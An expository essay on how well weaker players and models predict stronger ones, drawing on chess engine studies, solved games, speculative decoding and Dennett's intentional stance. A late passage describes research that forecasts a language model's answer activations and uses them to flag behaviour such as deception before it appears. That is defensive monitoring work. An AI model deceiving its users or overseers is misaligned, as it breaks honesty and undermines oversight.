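In ordinary positions, even modest players often choose the same move as a strong engine. *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (Regan and Haworth, 2011) compared tournament players' moves with the choices of Rybka 3, the top-rated engine from 2007 to 2010. The comparison used games between players of nearly equal rating and left out the first eight turns of each game, repetitions, and positions where one side was more than three pawns ahead. The table gives some of the results for games from 2006 to 2009. The average error is the average value a player's moves lost, in pawns, according to the engine's evaluation, scaled down when one side already had an advantage.

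| Players' Elo rating | Agreement with first choice | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 2700 | 56.3% | 0.056 |
| 2500 | 53.1% | 0.071 |
| 2200 | 48.3% | 0.092 |
| 2000 | 46.1% | 0.115 |
| 1600 | 42.9% | 0.137 |

Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* puts the rating threshold for master at 2200 and for grandmaster at 2500. At the setting used here, Rybka probably played at 2650 to 2700. The top row therefore compares players with an engine of about their own strength, and the other rows compare players with a stronger engine.

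A player rated 1600 could expect to score about two points in a thousand games against a player rated 2700. Yet the 1600-rated players chose the engine's move only 13 percentage points less often than the 2700-rated players, partly because forced moves raise everyone's rate of agreement. The weaker players missed the engine's move about 1.3 times as often, but their average error was 2.4 times as large, so each miss was nearly twice as bad on average. A count of matching moves leaves out much of the difference in strength because it ignores how bad the misses are.

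Regan and Haworth went on to build a model that rates players by their moves instead of their results. Let δ be the scaled difference between the engine's evaluations of its best move and of some other move. The model first computes

y = e^(−(δ/s)^c)

and then gives the other move a probability of p₀^(1/y), where p₀ is the probability of the best move. It picks p₀ so that all the probabilities add up to 1. The number s describes how small a difference the player can detect, with lower values for stronger players, and c describes how reliably the player avoids moves that look inferior. Regan and Haworth's fitted value of s rises from 0.080 for players rated 2700 to 0.168 for players rated 1600.

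If a position has just two legal moves and one is worse by 0.1, the model gives a 2700 player a 69 percent chance of choosing the better move and a 1600 player a 64 percent chance. If it is worse by 1, the chances are 93 and 82 percent. The stronger player's advantage is larger when the difference between the moves is larger.

Below master level, however, a player can improve a great deal and still be hardly any better at naming the engine's move. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) reports how often versions of Leela matched human moves. One version matched 40 percent of them, whether the humans were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900, and the best version reached 46 percent. Since agreement is mutual, the 1900s found that first version's move no more often than the 1100s did. In Regan and Haworth's data, too, agreement rises by only two percentage points between 1600 and 1900, and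 most of the increase comes above 1900.

### Skill or imitation?

Weaker players predict many of a stronger player's moves by looking for the best move they can find, and the argument for Vinge's Principle allows for this. On puzzles selected to be hard, grandmasters missed three-quarters of AlphaZero's moves, and they still missed more than half after the lesson.

The players seem to have improved by acquiring part of AlphaZero's skill, since they had to find moves they would play themselves, in positions they had not seen, and give sound reasons for them. If so, they became better at predicting AlphaZero's moves as they became better at chess, which is what we would expect from the argument.

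The grandmasters might have picked up AlphaZero's habits without becoming stronger. Schut and colleagues scored answers by whether they matched AlphaZero's, and did not test whether the players won more games afterwards. Some of AlphaZero's choices are of little use to a person. In one position in the preprint, it plays the pawn move g4, which leads to a draw and offers a human no practical gain. AlphaZero also learned to play the best move against any opponent, while people try to exploit an opponent's fatigue or lack of time. Success at puzzles doesn't guarantee strength either. Miłosz and colleagues found that extra puzzle training lowered a Leela network's rating by 258 Elo points.

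Skill seems the slightly more likely explanation. AlphaZero's choice of 9.Bg5 was more than a habit, because the sacrifice it prepares works only with the pawn on h6. A player who understands this has learned something about chess. The positions also came from disagreements between a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero, so the stronger version's moves should usually be improvements. The players did not copy everything they saw. In the preprint, one player failed to learn a concept, and in another case a grandmaster mentioned AlphaZero's move but did not choose it.

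Regan and Haworth's method could be used to test whether the players became stronger or only learned AlphaZero's habits. An independent engine could evaluate every answer from before and after the lesson, including the wrong ones. If the players became stronger, their remaining wrong answers should be less serious mistakes on average. If they only learned AlphaZero's habits, they should match its moves more often mainly where several moves are about equally good, and their wrong answers should be as serious as before. Outsiders can't run this check because Schut and colleagues withheld the individual answers to protect the players' privacy.

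## Solved games, forced moves and ties

The grandmasters missed most of AlphaZero's moves because Schut and colleagues chose positions where the right move was hard to see. In many other positions, anyone who knows the game can predict a stronger player's move.

### Moves that anyone can foresee

The squares of a noughts and crosses board are numbered here from 1 to 9, left to right, starting with the top row. If Cross opens in corner square 1, seven of Nought's eight possible replies lose. In each line of the table, Cross threatens to complete a row, Nought has to block, and Cross then makes two threats at once.

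| Nought's reply | Cross plays | Nought blocks on | Cross plays | Cross can now win on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 9 | 7 | 3 or 4 |
| 3 | 7 | 4 | 9 | 5 or 8 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 7 or 9 |
| 9 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 4 or 5 |

Replies on 4, 7 and 8 are mirror images of replies on 2, 3 and 6, so they lose too. Only a reply in the centre, square 5, avoids a forced loss. Someone who has worked this out can predict that any competent opponent trying not to lose, even a superintelligence, will play there. Arbital exempts games that a person can play perfectly from Vinge's Principle, but only if the domain is "sufficiently closed" as well as extremely simple. If the opponent could also bribe the scorekeeper, for example, it would have an option that the table leaves out.

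If a player has only one legal move, a forecaster needs to know only the rules to predict it. In checkers, a player who can capture a piece must do so. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) gives an opening in which White moves a piece to where Black can take it, and taking it is Black's only legal third move of the game.

"Checkers Is Solved" announced a computer proof, begun in 1989, that checkers is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. The proof includes a strategy that never loses from the starting position. But checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, and the strategy relies on a database of 39 trillion endgame positions, which nobody could memorise. Although checkers is solved, it is too complex for people to play perfectly unaided, and Vinge's Principle still applies to them.

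Chess as a whole is unsolved, but complete tables exist for endings with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. A program builds such a table by working backwards. It marks every checkmate, then every position where a player can deliver one, then every position where all of the other player's moves lead to one of those, and so on. Any position still unmarked at the end is a draw.

In February 2026 the chess website Lichess added tables for some eight-piece endings. The set, called *Op1*, covers positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on the same file. These make up 1.3 percent of legal eight-piece positions but about half of those that players reach. *Tablebase revelations* (2026) reports that one win in the new tables takes 584 moves if the players ignore the fifty-move rule.

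A move can be the only good one and still be very hard to find. In the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov, Black had only one drawing move, a bishop retreat into the corner. According to Lichess, analysts took about thirty years to establish this. More often the only good move is obvious, as when a player recaptures a piece. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* found that programs predicted people's moves more accurately when the best move was much better than the second best.

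### The fortieth move

Under the argument for Vinge's Principle, a weaker player could still foresee all but one of a stronger player's moves, and a simple ending shows how that one miss can decide the game. Suppose a strong player is Black and, at move 40, has only a king left, which is on e7. White has a king on e5 and a pawn on e6, directly in front of Black's king. Black has three legal moves, all to the back row.

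- **King to e8 draws.** White's king goes to d6 and Black's to d8, facing it. The pawn advances with check, and Black's king returns to e8 to block it. White can now keep the pawn only by moving the king to e6, which leaves Black without a legal move, and that is a draw by stalemate.
- **King to d8 loses.** White's king again goes to d6, and Black's king returns to e8. This time the pawn advances without giving check, and Black's king has to step out to f7. White's king goes to d7, and nothing can stop the pawn from becoming a queen.
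- **King to f8 loses** in the same way, on the other side of the pawn.

A weaker player has correctly predicted all 39 of Black's earlier moves and now expects Black's king to go to d8. Black, the stronger player, moves it to e8 and draws. If the weaker player had played Black and made the predicted moves, the game would have been the same up to this point, but the move to d8 would have lost it.

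Beginners' books teach this ending, and anyone who has studied it will find this move easy. They could predict it however strong Black was.

### When several moves are equally good

An equally strong player, or even a perfect one, may be unable to predict a player's exact moves. In noughts and crosses, suppose Cross opens in the centre. Nought loses by replying on the middle square of any side and draws by replying in any corner. The four corners are mirror images of one another, so none is better than the others. A forecaster with perfect knowledge of the game can tell that Nought should take a corner and that the game should end in a draw. But if Nought chooses the corner at random, the forecaster will name the right one only a quarter of the time.

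If Nought instead always takes the top left corner, a child who has watched a few of Nought's games can predict the move every time, without knowing why the side squares lose. The child plays worse than the forecaster who plays perfectly but predicts this opponent better, because Nought chooses among the corners by habit.

Equally good moves can also differ in how often they trap a weak opponent. Cross can secure a draw after opening in either the centre or a corner, but the corner is more likely to trap an opponent who replies at random, because seven of the eight replies lose, compared with four of eight after a centre opening. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, describe the same practice in chess, where a player may choose between two drawing moves by picking the one more likely to lead the opponent into a mistake.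 To predict the choice, a forecaster who knows the true value of every position would still have to know what the player thinks of the opponent.

Programs that play chess endings perfectly also need a rule for choosing among winning moves. Lichess describes three such rules. The first minimises the number of moves to checkmate. The second minimises the number of moves to a "conversion", meaning checkmate or a capture or promotion that keeps the win. The third also counts pawn moves that keep the win, which helps to avoid a draw under the fifty-move rule. Suppose that White's queen can either take a rook or force checkmate in two moves. A program using the first rule forces checkmate. One using the second may take the rook, because that is a conversion in one move, even if it delays checkmate by a move. Both programs play perfectly, but even a perfect player would need to know which rule a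 program uses to predict its move.

*Othello is Solved* (2023) reports that Othello is also a draw and describes a perfect player that follows one particular drawn game until its opponent departs from it. Anyone with the record of that game can predict the program's moves until then, even if they can't play Othello well.

Arbital sets exact ties aside as unlikely when a program searches deeply and calculates precise scores. This is reasonable for the scores a single program gives its moves. But the true value of a chess position can only be a win, a draw or a loss, so many moves with different scores are in fact equally good. Another program of the same strength may score those moves slightly differently and choose a different one.

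*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* compared the moves that different chess engines chose in positions from amateur games. Stockfish, searching 15 plies deep, agreed with the strongest version of Leela tested only 47 percent of the time. Two networks trained to imitate human players, one on players rated around 1100 and the other on players rated around 1900, agreed 65 percent of the time. Some of the disagreements between Stockfish and Leela were probably mistakes by one of them rather than ties between equally good moves, but the result still shows that two very strong players can be poor predictors of each other.

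### Predicting weaker players

Even a perfect player who knew an opponent's habits would have trouble predicting the opponent's mistakes. Anderson and colleagues used tables for endings with up to six pieces to find mistakes in 24.6 million positions from amateur games and 880,000 from top-level tournament games. They counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. Suppose that a player has n legal moves, of which b are mistakes. A simple formula roughly fits the players' results:

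chance of a mistake = b / (c(n − b) + b)

A player is c times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given mistake, where c was about 15 for the amateurs and about 100 for the tournament players.

In the king and pawn ending above, Black has three legal moves and two of them are mistakes. The formula gives an amateur a 12 percent chance of going wrong (2/17) and a tournament player a 2 percent chance (2/102). If only one of 20 legal moves is sound, the chances rise to 56 percent for the amateur and 16 percent for the tournament player, so a forecaster who looked up the right move and expected the amateur to play it would be wrong more often than not. These are averages, and individual positions can be much easier or harder. In some common endings, higher-rated amateurs made more mistakes than lower-rated ones, so a forecaster can't assume that every mistake becomes rarer with skill.

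*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* introduced nine Maia networks in 2020, trained to predict people's chess moves, including their mistakes. Each learned from 12 million online games between players in a single 100-point rating band, and the bands ran from 1100 to 1900. At their best, the five Maia networks with published peak results matched 50.8 to 52.9 percent of human moves. The chess engines Leela and Stockfish matched at most 46.0 and 41.1 percent, although both played far better than the people they were predicting.

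Each Maia network predicted moves most accurately for players rated close to those it had learned from. Letting the networks search ahead before predicting reduced their accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. Search usually makes a chess program stronger, but people don't see everything that a search finds.

The strongest version of Stockfish tested still predicted the moves of players at almost every level better than the weaker versions did. Amateurs play many good moves, and an engine has to be fairly strong to find them. But several of the stronger versions predicted human moves about equally well, despite large differences in playing strength.

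Later programs have improved on these results. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced the nine networks with a single one for all skill levels, trained on 169 million games. Monroe and colleagues tested the original Maia and its successors on the same set of positions. Maia scored 51.6 percent, Maia-2 52.0 percent, a larger program called Allie 55.9 percent and their own Maia-3 57.1 percent. *Otter* (2026) reports 55.2 percent on other data for a program that also uses information about time and history. A version that saw only the position on the board scored 7.6 points lower, at 47.6 percent.

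No predictor of this kind can get close to 100 percent accuracy. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) points out that an amateur who meets the same position twice won't always play the same move.

Chess skill is more useful for predicting very strong players. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) combines Maia-3, which proposes 16 moves that a person might play, with Stockfish, which scores them. A small network then uses the scores to adjust Maia-3's probabilities. This raised accuracy from 60.1 to 66.1 percent on blitz games by Lichess players rated above 3000. The scores helped most where the move Maia-3 rated most likely had a tactical flaw that the human player had avoided. Information about each player's style added only another 0.2 percentage points. Stockfish had scored few of the positions from players rated below 2800, so the experiment doesn't show at what level the scores start to help.

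The argument for Vinge's Principle therefore shows that predicting all of a player's moves in a rich domain requires at least equal competence, but not that such competence is enough. Even a far more competent forecaster may fail, because the player can choose among equally good moves by habit and can make mistakes that the forecaster would not.

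## A small language model that guesses a larger one's words

A small language model can guess much of what a larger one will write, just as weaker chess players can predict many of a stronger player's moves. Engineers use these guesses to speed up large models, a technique called speculative decoding, and researchers have measured how often the guesses are right.

### Guess first, check afterwards

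A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, then either draws one at random according to those probabilities or picks the most probable. A large model has to run once for every token it writes, but it can check several proposed tokens in a single run because it processes them in parallel. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022) based a procedure on this in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*.

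1. A small draft model writes the next few tokens, for example four.
2. The large model runs once on the text with all four added, which gives its own probabilities at each place.
3. The program goes through the draft in order. Suppose the draft model gave a token probability q and the large model gives it p. If p is at least q, the token stays. If p is smaller, it stays with probability p/q.
4. At the first rejection, the program throws away the rest of the draft and draws a replacement from the tokens that the large model rates as more likely than the draft model does, in proportion to the difference. If all four tokens stay, the large model adds a fifth.

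Suppose the next word in a report on share prices can only be "rose" or "fell". The draft model gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, while the large model gives them 0.5 each. The program always keeps a drafted "fell" but keeps a drafted "rose" with probability 0.5/0.7, so it drafts and keeps "rose" half the time. It rejects the draft the remaining 20 percent of the time and writes "fell" instead. Each word therefore appears half the time, exactly as if the large model had written alone. Leviathan and colleagues prove that this works for any two sets of probabilities, so a bad draft model slows the program down but never changes the probability of any text.

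The acceptance rate in the example is 0.8, which is the smaller of the two probabilities for each word, added up (0.5 + 0.3). In general it is

a = Σ min(p, q) = 1 − ½ Σ |p − q|

where the sums run over all tokens. The quantity subtracted from 1 is the total variation distance between the two models' probabilities. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no possible token in common. No other checking rule that preserves the large model's probabilities could accept more drafts, because a token can't be both drafted and written more often than the smaller of its two probabilities.

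If every draft token has the same chance a of acceptance, independently of the others, a run with k draft tokens produces on average

1 + a + a² + … + aᵏ = (1 − aᵏ⁺¹)/(1 − a)

tokens. The 1 is the token that the large model always supplies, and each later term is the chance that the draft survives that far. With a = 0.8 and k = 4 the result is about 3.4, so the large model runs about 3.4 times less often.

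Acceptance is a looser standard than exact prediction. If both models gave 37 tokens a probability of 1 in 37 each, every draft token would be accepted, although two independent draws would match only once in 37 times. Meng (2026), in *Speculative Acceptance Does Not Decay with Position*, points out that acceptance can also be high when the models' most probable tokens differ. If one model gives two tokens probabilities of 51 and 49 percent and the other gives them 49 and 51, their most probable tokens never match, yet the acceptance rate is 98 percent. The two standards coincide only when both models always write their most probable token, in which case the acceptance rate is how often they choose the same one.

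### How often the guesses pass

The table gives some acceptance rates for models that draw their tokens at random. The rates from Leviathan and colleagues are from 2022, and those from *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding* (2026) and Meng are recent. Sizes are in parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network.

| Draft model | Large model | Text | Acceptance rate | Source |
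|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of word pairs | T5, 11 billion | Translation | 0.19 | Leviathan and colleagues |
| T5, 77 million | T5, 11 billion | Translation | 0.62 | Leviathan and colleagues |
| LaMDA, 100 million | LaMDA, 137 billion | Dialogue | 0.57 | Leviathan and colleagues |
| LaMDA, 8 billion | LaMDA, 137 billion | Dialogue | 0.74 | Leviathan and colleagues |
| 1 billion | 7 billion | Reasoning | 0.53 | *Acceptance Dynamics* |
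| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5 billion | DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7 billion | Maths | 0.92 | Meng |

The draft model in the first row only looks up which token tends to follow the last one. It can't translate, but the target model, which can, still accepts nearly a fifth of its guesses. Within the LaMDA family, a larger draft model guesses better. Across families, the size gap between draft and target is a poor predictor of accuracy. A draft model with a seventh of its target's parameters did slightly worse than one with less than a thousandth of its target's, although the texts and settings differed.

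Meng's acceptance rate was probably high largely because both models had been trained on outputs from the same reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. Their text also contained many tokens that were nearly determined by the preceding text. The large model accepted at least 93 percent of drafted numbers and mathematical operators. With five draft tokens and an acceptance rate of 0.922, the formula predicts 4.94 tokens per run, and Meng measured 4.97.

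A high acceptance rate doesn't show which model is more competent. Its formula is symmetric in p and q, so on any given text each model predicts the other equally well. In *Judge Decoding*, Bachmann, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2025) swapped the roles of two Llama models. The 8-billion-parameter model accepted slightly fewer of the 405-billion-parameter model's drafted tokens than the larger model accepted of the smaller one's.

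They also took answers written by GPT-4o, then a leading model, and counted how many tokens matched the larger Llama's first choice before the first mismatch. The average was only about two. If the chance of a match were constant, about two in every three tokens would match. The true rate over whole answers may well be higher, because a writer has more freedom in the opening words. The mismatches often came in good answers that the larger Llama would have worded differently. Skill at answering questions is therefore of limited help in predicting another good writer's words, just as a perfect player of noughts and crosses can't tell which corner an opponent will take.

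Researchers disagree about whether guessing gets harder as a text gets longer. *Test-Time Speculation* (2026) reports that, on maths problems, the average number of accepted tokens per run fell from 3.7 over the first 10,000 tokens to 1.5 over the last 10,000. Its draft models were small networks trained specially for drafting, mostly on much shorter texts. Meng used ordinary small models and found no decline over the first 8,000 to 12,000 tokens. Acceptance was slightly higher in the second half of each solution, partly because the later text contains more routine calculation. The decline therefore seems to come from the draft models' training, so it isn't evidence that a stronger model's reasoning gets harder to follow as it goes on. *Speculative Decoding* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of accepted tokens also varies a great deal with the request and the dataset.

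Meng's rejections did cluster at certain words. The acceptance rate was 0.79 on words such as "wait", "however" and "check", which a reasoning model uses when it re-examines its own work. The rate fell to 0.44 with a draft model of similar size that had not learned from DeepSeek-R1.

### Whether the missed tokens carry the ability

A small model that correctly guesses nine in ten of a larger model's tokens may still miss the ones that matter. In *R2R*, Fu, Ge and colleagues (2025) examined this with two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The small one, which Meng later used for drafting, had 1.5 billion parameters, and the large one had 32 billion. They took 7.6 million tokens written by the large model and recorded where the small model would have written a different token. At each difference, they had the large model finish the sentence from both versions, and a third model judged whether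 the meaning had changed.

| Type of question | Different token | Change of meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 6.8% | 2.8% |
| Programming | 10.3% | 4.7% |
| General questions | 20.2% | 9.7% |
| All | 10.8% | 4.9% |

More than half of the differences were harmless, such as "let us" for "let's". In one that wasn't, the large model wrote that a square was hard to compute and should be rewritten, while the small model immediately gave a number.

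The small model alone solved 12 percent of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and the large model alone solved 57 percent. Fu and colleagues trained a small network, the router, to recognise from the small model's outputs when its next token would change the meaning. The large model wrote those tokens, about 12 percent of the total, and the small model wrote the rest. Together they solved 55 percent of the problems.

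The pair's performance depended heavily on which tokens the large model wrote. When Fu and colleagues trained the router to call on the large model wherever the two models differed, even where the difference was harmless, the pair solved only 40 percent of the problems, even though the large model wrote slightly more of the text.

Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, found a similar pattern between a basic model with 0.6 billion parameters and a reasoning model with 8 billion. They let the reasoning model write one token wherever the two models' probabilities differed especially widely, and compared this with replacing tokens at random.

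| Who writes | Share of tokens from the large model | Average accuracy on six maths tests |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0% | 13.0% |
| Small model, random tokens replaced | 25% | 26.4% |
| Small model, largest disagreements replaced | about 4% | 29.1% |
| Small model, largest disagreements replaced | about 13% | 52.4% |
| Large model | 100% | 78.1% |

Words that plan or check the work made up 1.9 percent of the small model's text but a third of the replacements. A typical replacement of this kind started a sentence such as "Wait, let me check again", and the small model then continued the arithmetic.

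So a small share of the tokens accounts for a large part of the difference in ability, much as a single king move decided the pawn ending. This doesn't mean that the small model has nine-tenths of the large one's ability, because the large model processes the whole text so far to choose even one token, and its choice may depend on mistakes that the small model missed. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, the large model also had to run at every token to find the disagreements. Fu and colleagues' router could instead rely on the small model's own uncertainty, which was 3.8 times as high on average at tokens that changed the meaning. A weaker predictor's uncertainty can therefore be a useful warning that its next guess is likely to be wrong, even though the predictor can't supply the right one.

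Even a small percentage of differences adds up in a long text. The large model's answers to AIME problems averaged 15,200 tokens. At the rates for maths in Fu and colleagues' table, the small model would differ from the large one about 1,000 times in an answer of that length and change the meaning about 400 times.

The acceptance and agreement rates measure how well a small model guesses while following a larger one's text. After each wrong guess, the next guess starts from what the large model wrote. When the small model writes alone, it has to continue from its own mistakes, a problem that Rajaraman and colleagues described for imitators in general. On AIME, the small model's answers were nearly twice as long as the large model's and usually wrong.

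### Training on a stronger model's reasoning

Training the small model on more of the strong model's work, the obvious remedy, can backfire. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained ten models on solutions to 7,500 maths problems and tested them on five sets of other problems. Some solutions were short, and others were the long, self-questioning kind that reasoning models write. A model with 32 billion parameters averaged 73.0 percent after training on the long solutions and 59.3 percent after training on the short ones. A model with 1.5 billion parameters did better with the short solutions, averaging 34.2 percent compared with 27.0 percent for the long ones. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, also learned more from a teacher with 3 billion parameters than from one with 72 billion.

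The training changed the models' use of words such as "wait" and "but" more than anything else. A small model may therefore pick up the habit of pausing to check its work without gaining the ability to check it. Similarly, one Leela network got better at matching puzzle solutions but worse at chess.

Training can partly overcome this barrier. Li and colleagues got the best results for a 3-billion-parameter model by mixing one long solution with every four short ones, though their training set was small, at 7,500 problems. In Shen and colleagues' tests, a version of the 0.6-billion-parameter model with much more training in reasoning averaged 43.4 percent, over three times the basic model's score.

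### When predicting a text is harder than writing it

Language models first learn by predicting text that people wrote. Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that predicting a text can require more intelligence than writing it. He was replying to some people who had concluded that this training could never make a model more intelligent than the writers.

Suppose a web page lists the number 8,633 followed by its prime factors, 89 and 97. The writer only had to choose two primes and multiply them, but a reader predicting what comes after 8,633 must factor it. That is easy for a number this small. If the primes have hundreds of digits, a computer can still multiply them in a fraction of a second, but no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer recover them from the product in any practical time.

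Yudkowsky also gave less contrived examples. The results section of a scientific paper reports findings that the researchers could not have predicted before running the experiment. An essay may have taken days to write, but the model has to predict each word in one pass. As in chess, a predictor also has to foresee a particular person's mistakes. A model that predicted all of this well would have to be far more capable than the writers, and training still rewards improvement after the model reaches their level.

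In the example of the factors, the writer has more information than the reader because the writer knew the primes before writing down their product. Similarly, a human author may have notes that even a perfect reasoner can't read. A draft model, however, works from the same text as the large model. Anyone with a copy of the large model and enough computing power could recompute its probabilities exactly, leaving only the random draw unknown. The draft model's errors therefore come from its limited ability and its different training.

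Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, objected to Yudkowsky's further claim that a language model's training task is harder than being a human. Human brains also predict their sensory input, and that task has no upper limit either. Predicting perfectly what a physicist will see on a screen, for example, would require predicting the outcome of particle collisions. Kulveit argued that comparing the tasks makes sense only if the required level of performance is specified. Humans can predict their sensory input well enough to live as humans, but they can't predict text as well as GPT-4. GPT-4 could do the second task but not the first, so neither is simply harder.

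Paul Christiano, who also works on alignment, made the same point with a game of rock, paper, scissors in which a player sees the opponent's move in encrypted form before choosing. Winning every time would require breaking the encryption, which may be harder than proving a famous theorem. But a program that ignores the message and picks at random wins a third of the time, which takes no skill. The table of word pairs is a real example, since it predicts a translation model's words with some success without any knowledge of translation. Christiano also asked whether a model becomes capable in order to predict people or as a result of predicting them. In the second case, it might answer a question well because it has learned to reproduce the steps in people's reasoning.

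Yudkowsky answered that he had only meant to refute the idea that human-written text sets a ceiling on what a model can learn. Kulveit agreed that there is no such ceiling, but still thought parts of Yudkowsky's argument were invalid. The objections seem right about the comparison with being human. An ideal predictor's abilities reveal little about a real model's. Lists of large factors are so rare that a real model can fail at every one with almost no effect on its training loss. The reply still supports a more modest point, that a predictor as competent as the writer may be unable to foresee the next word, as with moves in chess.

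### Forecasts made before the first token

It may be possible to forecast something about a model's answer without guessing any of its words. *Context-Answer Metamodels* (He and Jiralerspong, November 2026) trained networks to do this for Qwen3.5, a 9-billion-parameter model. While a language model processes a question, it produces activations, the internal numbers from which it computes its output. Each network received those activations before the answer began. It had to predict the activations the model would produce while answering, averaged over all the tokens of each answer and over four different answers to the same question.

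He and Jiralerspong scored the forecasts with R², which is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for always guessing the average. After training on 500,000 questions, the best forecaster reached 0.88 on new questions from the same source, and 0.76 and 0.72 on two unfamiliar sets. The forecasts also carried some information about whether an answer would show unwanted behaviour such as deception. For each group of behaviours tested, the best-scoring type of forecast did at least slightly better than a prediction made directly from the question's activations.

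The forecaster also worked without the activations of the model it was forecasting. He and Jiralerspong gave the questions to Qwen2.5, an older model with 7 billion parameters, and used its activations instead.

| Model whose answers are forecast | R² from its own activations | R² from Qwen2.5's activations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Gemma 4, 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.82 |

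The older model made these forecasts only after training on answers to 100,000 questions from the model it was forecasting. The forecasts are also coarse. An average over a whole answer loses the order of the words, and much of the score may reflect the topic, because a question about cooking usually gets an answer about cooking. The forecasters that predicted how much a model's answers to the same question would vary overestimated the variation, by a factor of more than two for Gemma 4.

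## Dennett's chess player and the limits of predicting by rationality

A draft model predicts a larger model's words from patterns it learned in training. People more often predict each other by asking what it would make sense for the other person to do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett built a theory of mind on this method and explained it with a chess-playing computer. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) described three "stances" an opponent can take to predict the computer's moves.

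### Three stances towards a chess computer

From the physical stance, the opponent uses the machine's physical state and the laws of nature to trace what happens between the typed move and the printed reply. Dennett thought this would be pointless and enormously laborious but possible in principle, unless the machine contained something like a radium randomiser that amplified quantum effects. In practice, people use the physical stance mostly for breakdowns, such as predicting that a computer won't answer because nobody has plugged it in.

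An opponent who takes the design stance knows the program and predicts its moves by following its instructions, assuming that the hardware works. The clerk who calculates Deep Blue's moves on paper does this. Dennett wrote that by 1971 the best chess programs were too complex for even their designers to predict this way.

From the intentional stance, the opponent treats the computer as a rational agent, assuming that it works as designed and that its design is good enough to find the best move. The opponent then works out that move and expects the computer to play it. Dennett did not think it mattered here whether the computer really has beliefs and desires, as long as ascribing them gives useful predictions.

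Dennett thought a person's best hope of beating a chess computer was the intentional stance, which here means predicting that the computer will make the most rational move. An adversarial program that beat the Go AI KataGo is a counterexample, because it won by predicting KataGo's blunders.

### The recipe and its last step

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, set out the intentional stance as a recipe. (According to *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a summary for readers interested in AI alignment, he regarded this essay as "the flagship expression" of his position.)

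1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose. As a first approximation, it believes every truth that matters to its interests and that its experience has made available. A false belief needs a special explanation, such as a lie from someone it had reason to trust.
3. Work out what it ought to want. For people, the basic list includes survival, food, comfort and freedom from pain, along with whatever they think will get them these things.
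4. Work out what a rational agent with those beliefs and desires would do, and predict that it will do it.

The fourth step sometimes takes no effort. If a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, anyone can predict that it will go for the cheese. In chess, the second and third steps are usually easy, because both players can see the whole board and both want to win. Nearly all the difficulty is in the fourth step, where the predictor has to reason out the move.

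Dennett noted in 1971 that an opponent might fail to predict a chess computer's move because the opponent is worse than the computer at finding the best move, but he gave this only half a sentence. He also listed other reasons a forecast might fail. The opponent may not know the computer's goals or what information it has, which can include facts about the opponent, such as the opponent's weakness for exchanging knights for bishops. The goals may not favour any single move, or the program may have a flaw.

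The last of these limits how well the method can work. A predictor who follows the recipe names the best move it can find, which is also the move it would play in that position. The forecast is therefore right only when the predictor would have chosen the same move as the stronger player. Regan and Haworth's figures for how often players matched a chess engine's moves can be read as a measure of how often this kind of forecast succeeds. By that measure, even players as strong as the engine would often have failed to predict its move.

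Dennett reported that such predictions came true often enough to be useful. But in 1971 no computer had beaten a grandmaster, even at blitz, so a good human player was usually predicting a weaker opponent.

### One position, two forecasts

Suppose that a strong player has White and is about to move in this position.

| | King | Queen | Other pieces | Pawns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | g1 | c4 | knight on h6 | f2, g2, h2 |
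| Black | h8 | a3 | rook on f8, knight on c6 | g7, h7 |

A novice and a master both try to predict White's move. They agree that White sees every piece, knows the rules and wants to win.

The novice looks for something to capture and sees that nothing defends Black's knight on c6. Reasoning that a rational player takes free pieces, the novice predicts that White's queen will take the knight. That move loses because the queen was guarding the back row. Black's queen can now give check on a1, and White's only reply is to block with the queen on c1, where Black's queen captures it with checkmate.

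The master predicts that White's queen will go to g8, next to Black's king, where Black can take it without losing a piece in return. White's knight protects the queen, so the king can't take it and the rook has to. The knight then moves to f7 and gives check. Black's king can't move, because its own rook and pawns fill all the squares around it, and no black piece can take the knight. Chess players call this a smothered mate.

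Both forecasters ascribed the same beliefs and the same desire to White, and the novice went wrong only in working out which move followed from them. A somewhat better player might see the danger on the back row, notice that a black pawn is attacking White's knight, and wrongly predict that the knight will retreat. Learning more chess would help both the novice and this player more than learning about White's state of mind, which would not improve their forecasts.

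### Short lists and a Martian

Dennett claimed that the intentional stance narrows the list of moves a chess player might make, not that it usually gives the exact move. In *True Believers* he wrote that chess is interesting because players can't predict each other's moves, except when a move is forced. In a typical position, only "perhaps half a dozen" of the many legal moves have anything in their favor.

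The short list also depends on the predictor's skill, and a weaker player's list is most likely to miss a stronger player's surprising moves. White has 35 legal moves in the position above, and a novice who listed the six that looked best might well leave out the queen's move to g8, because it appears to give away White's most valuable piece.

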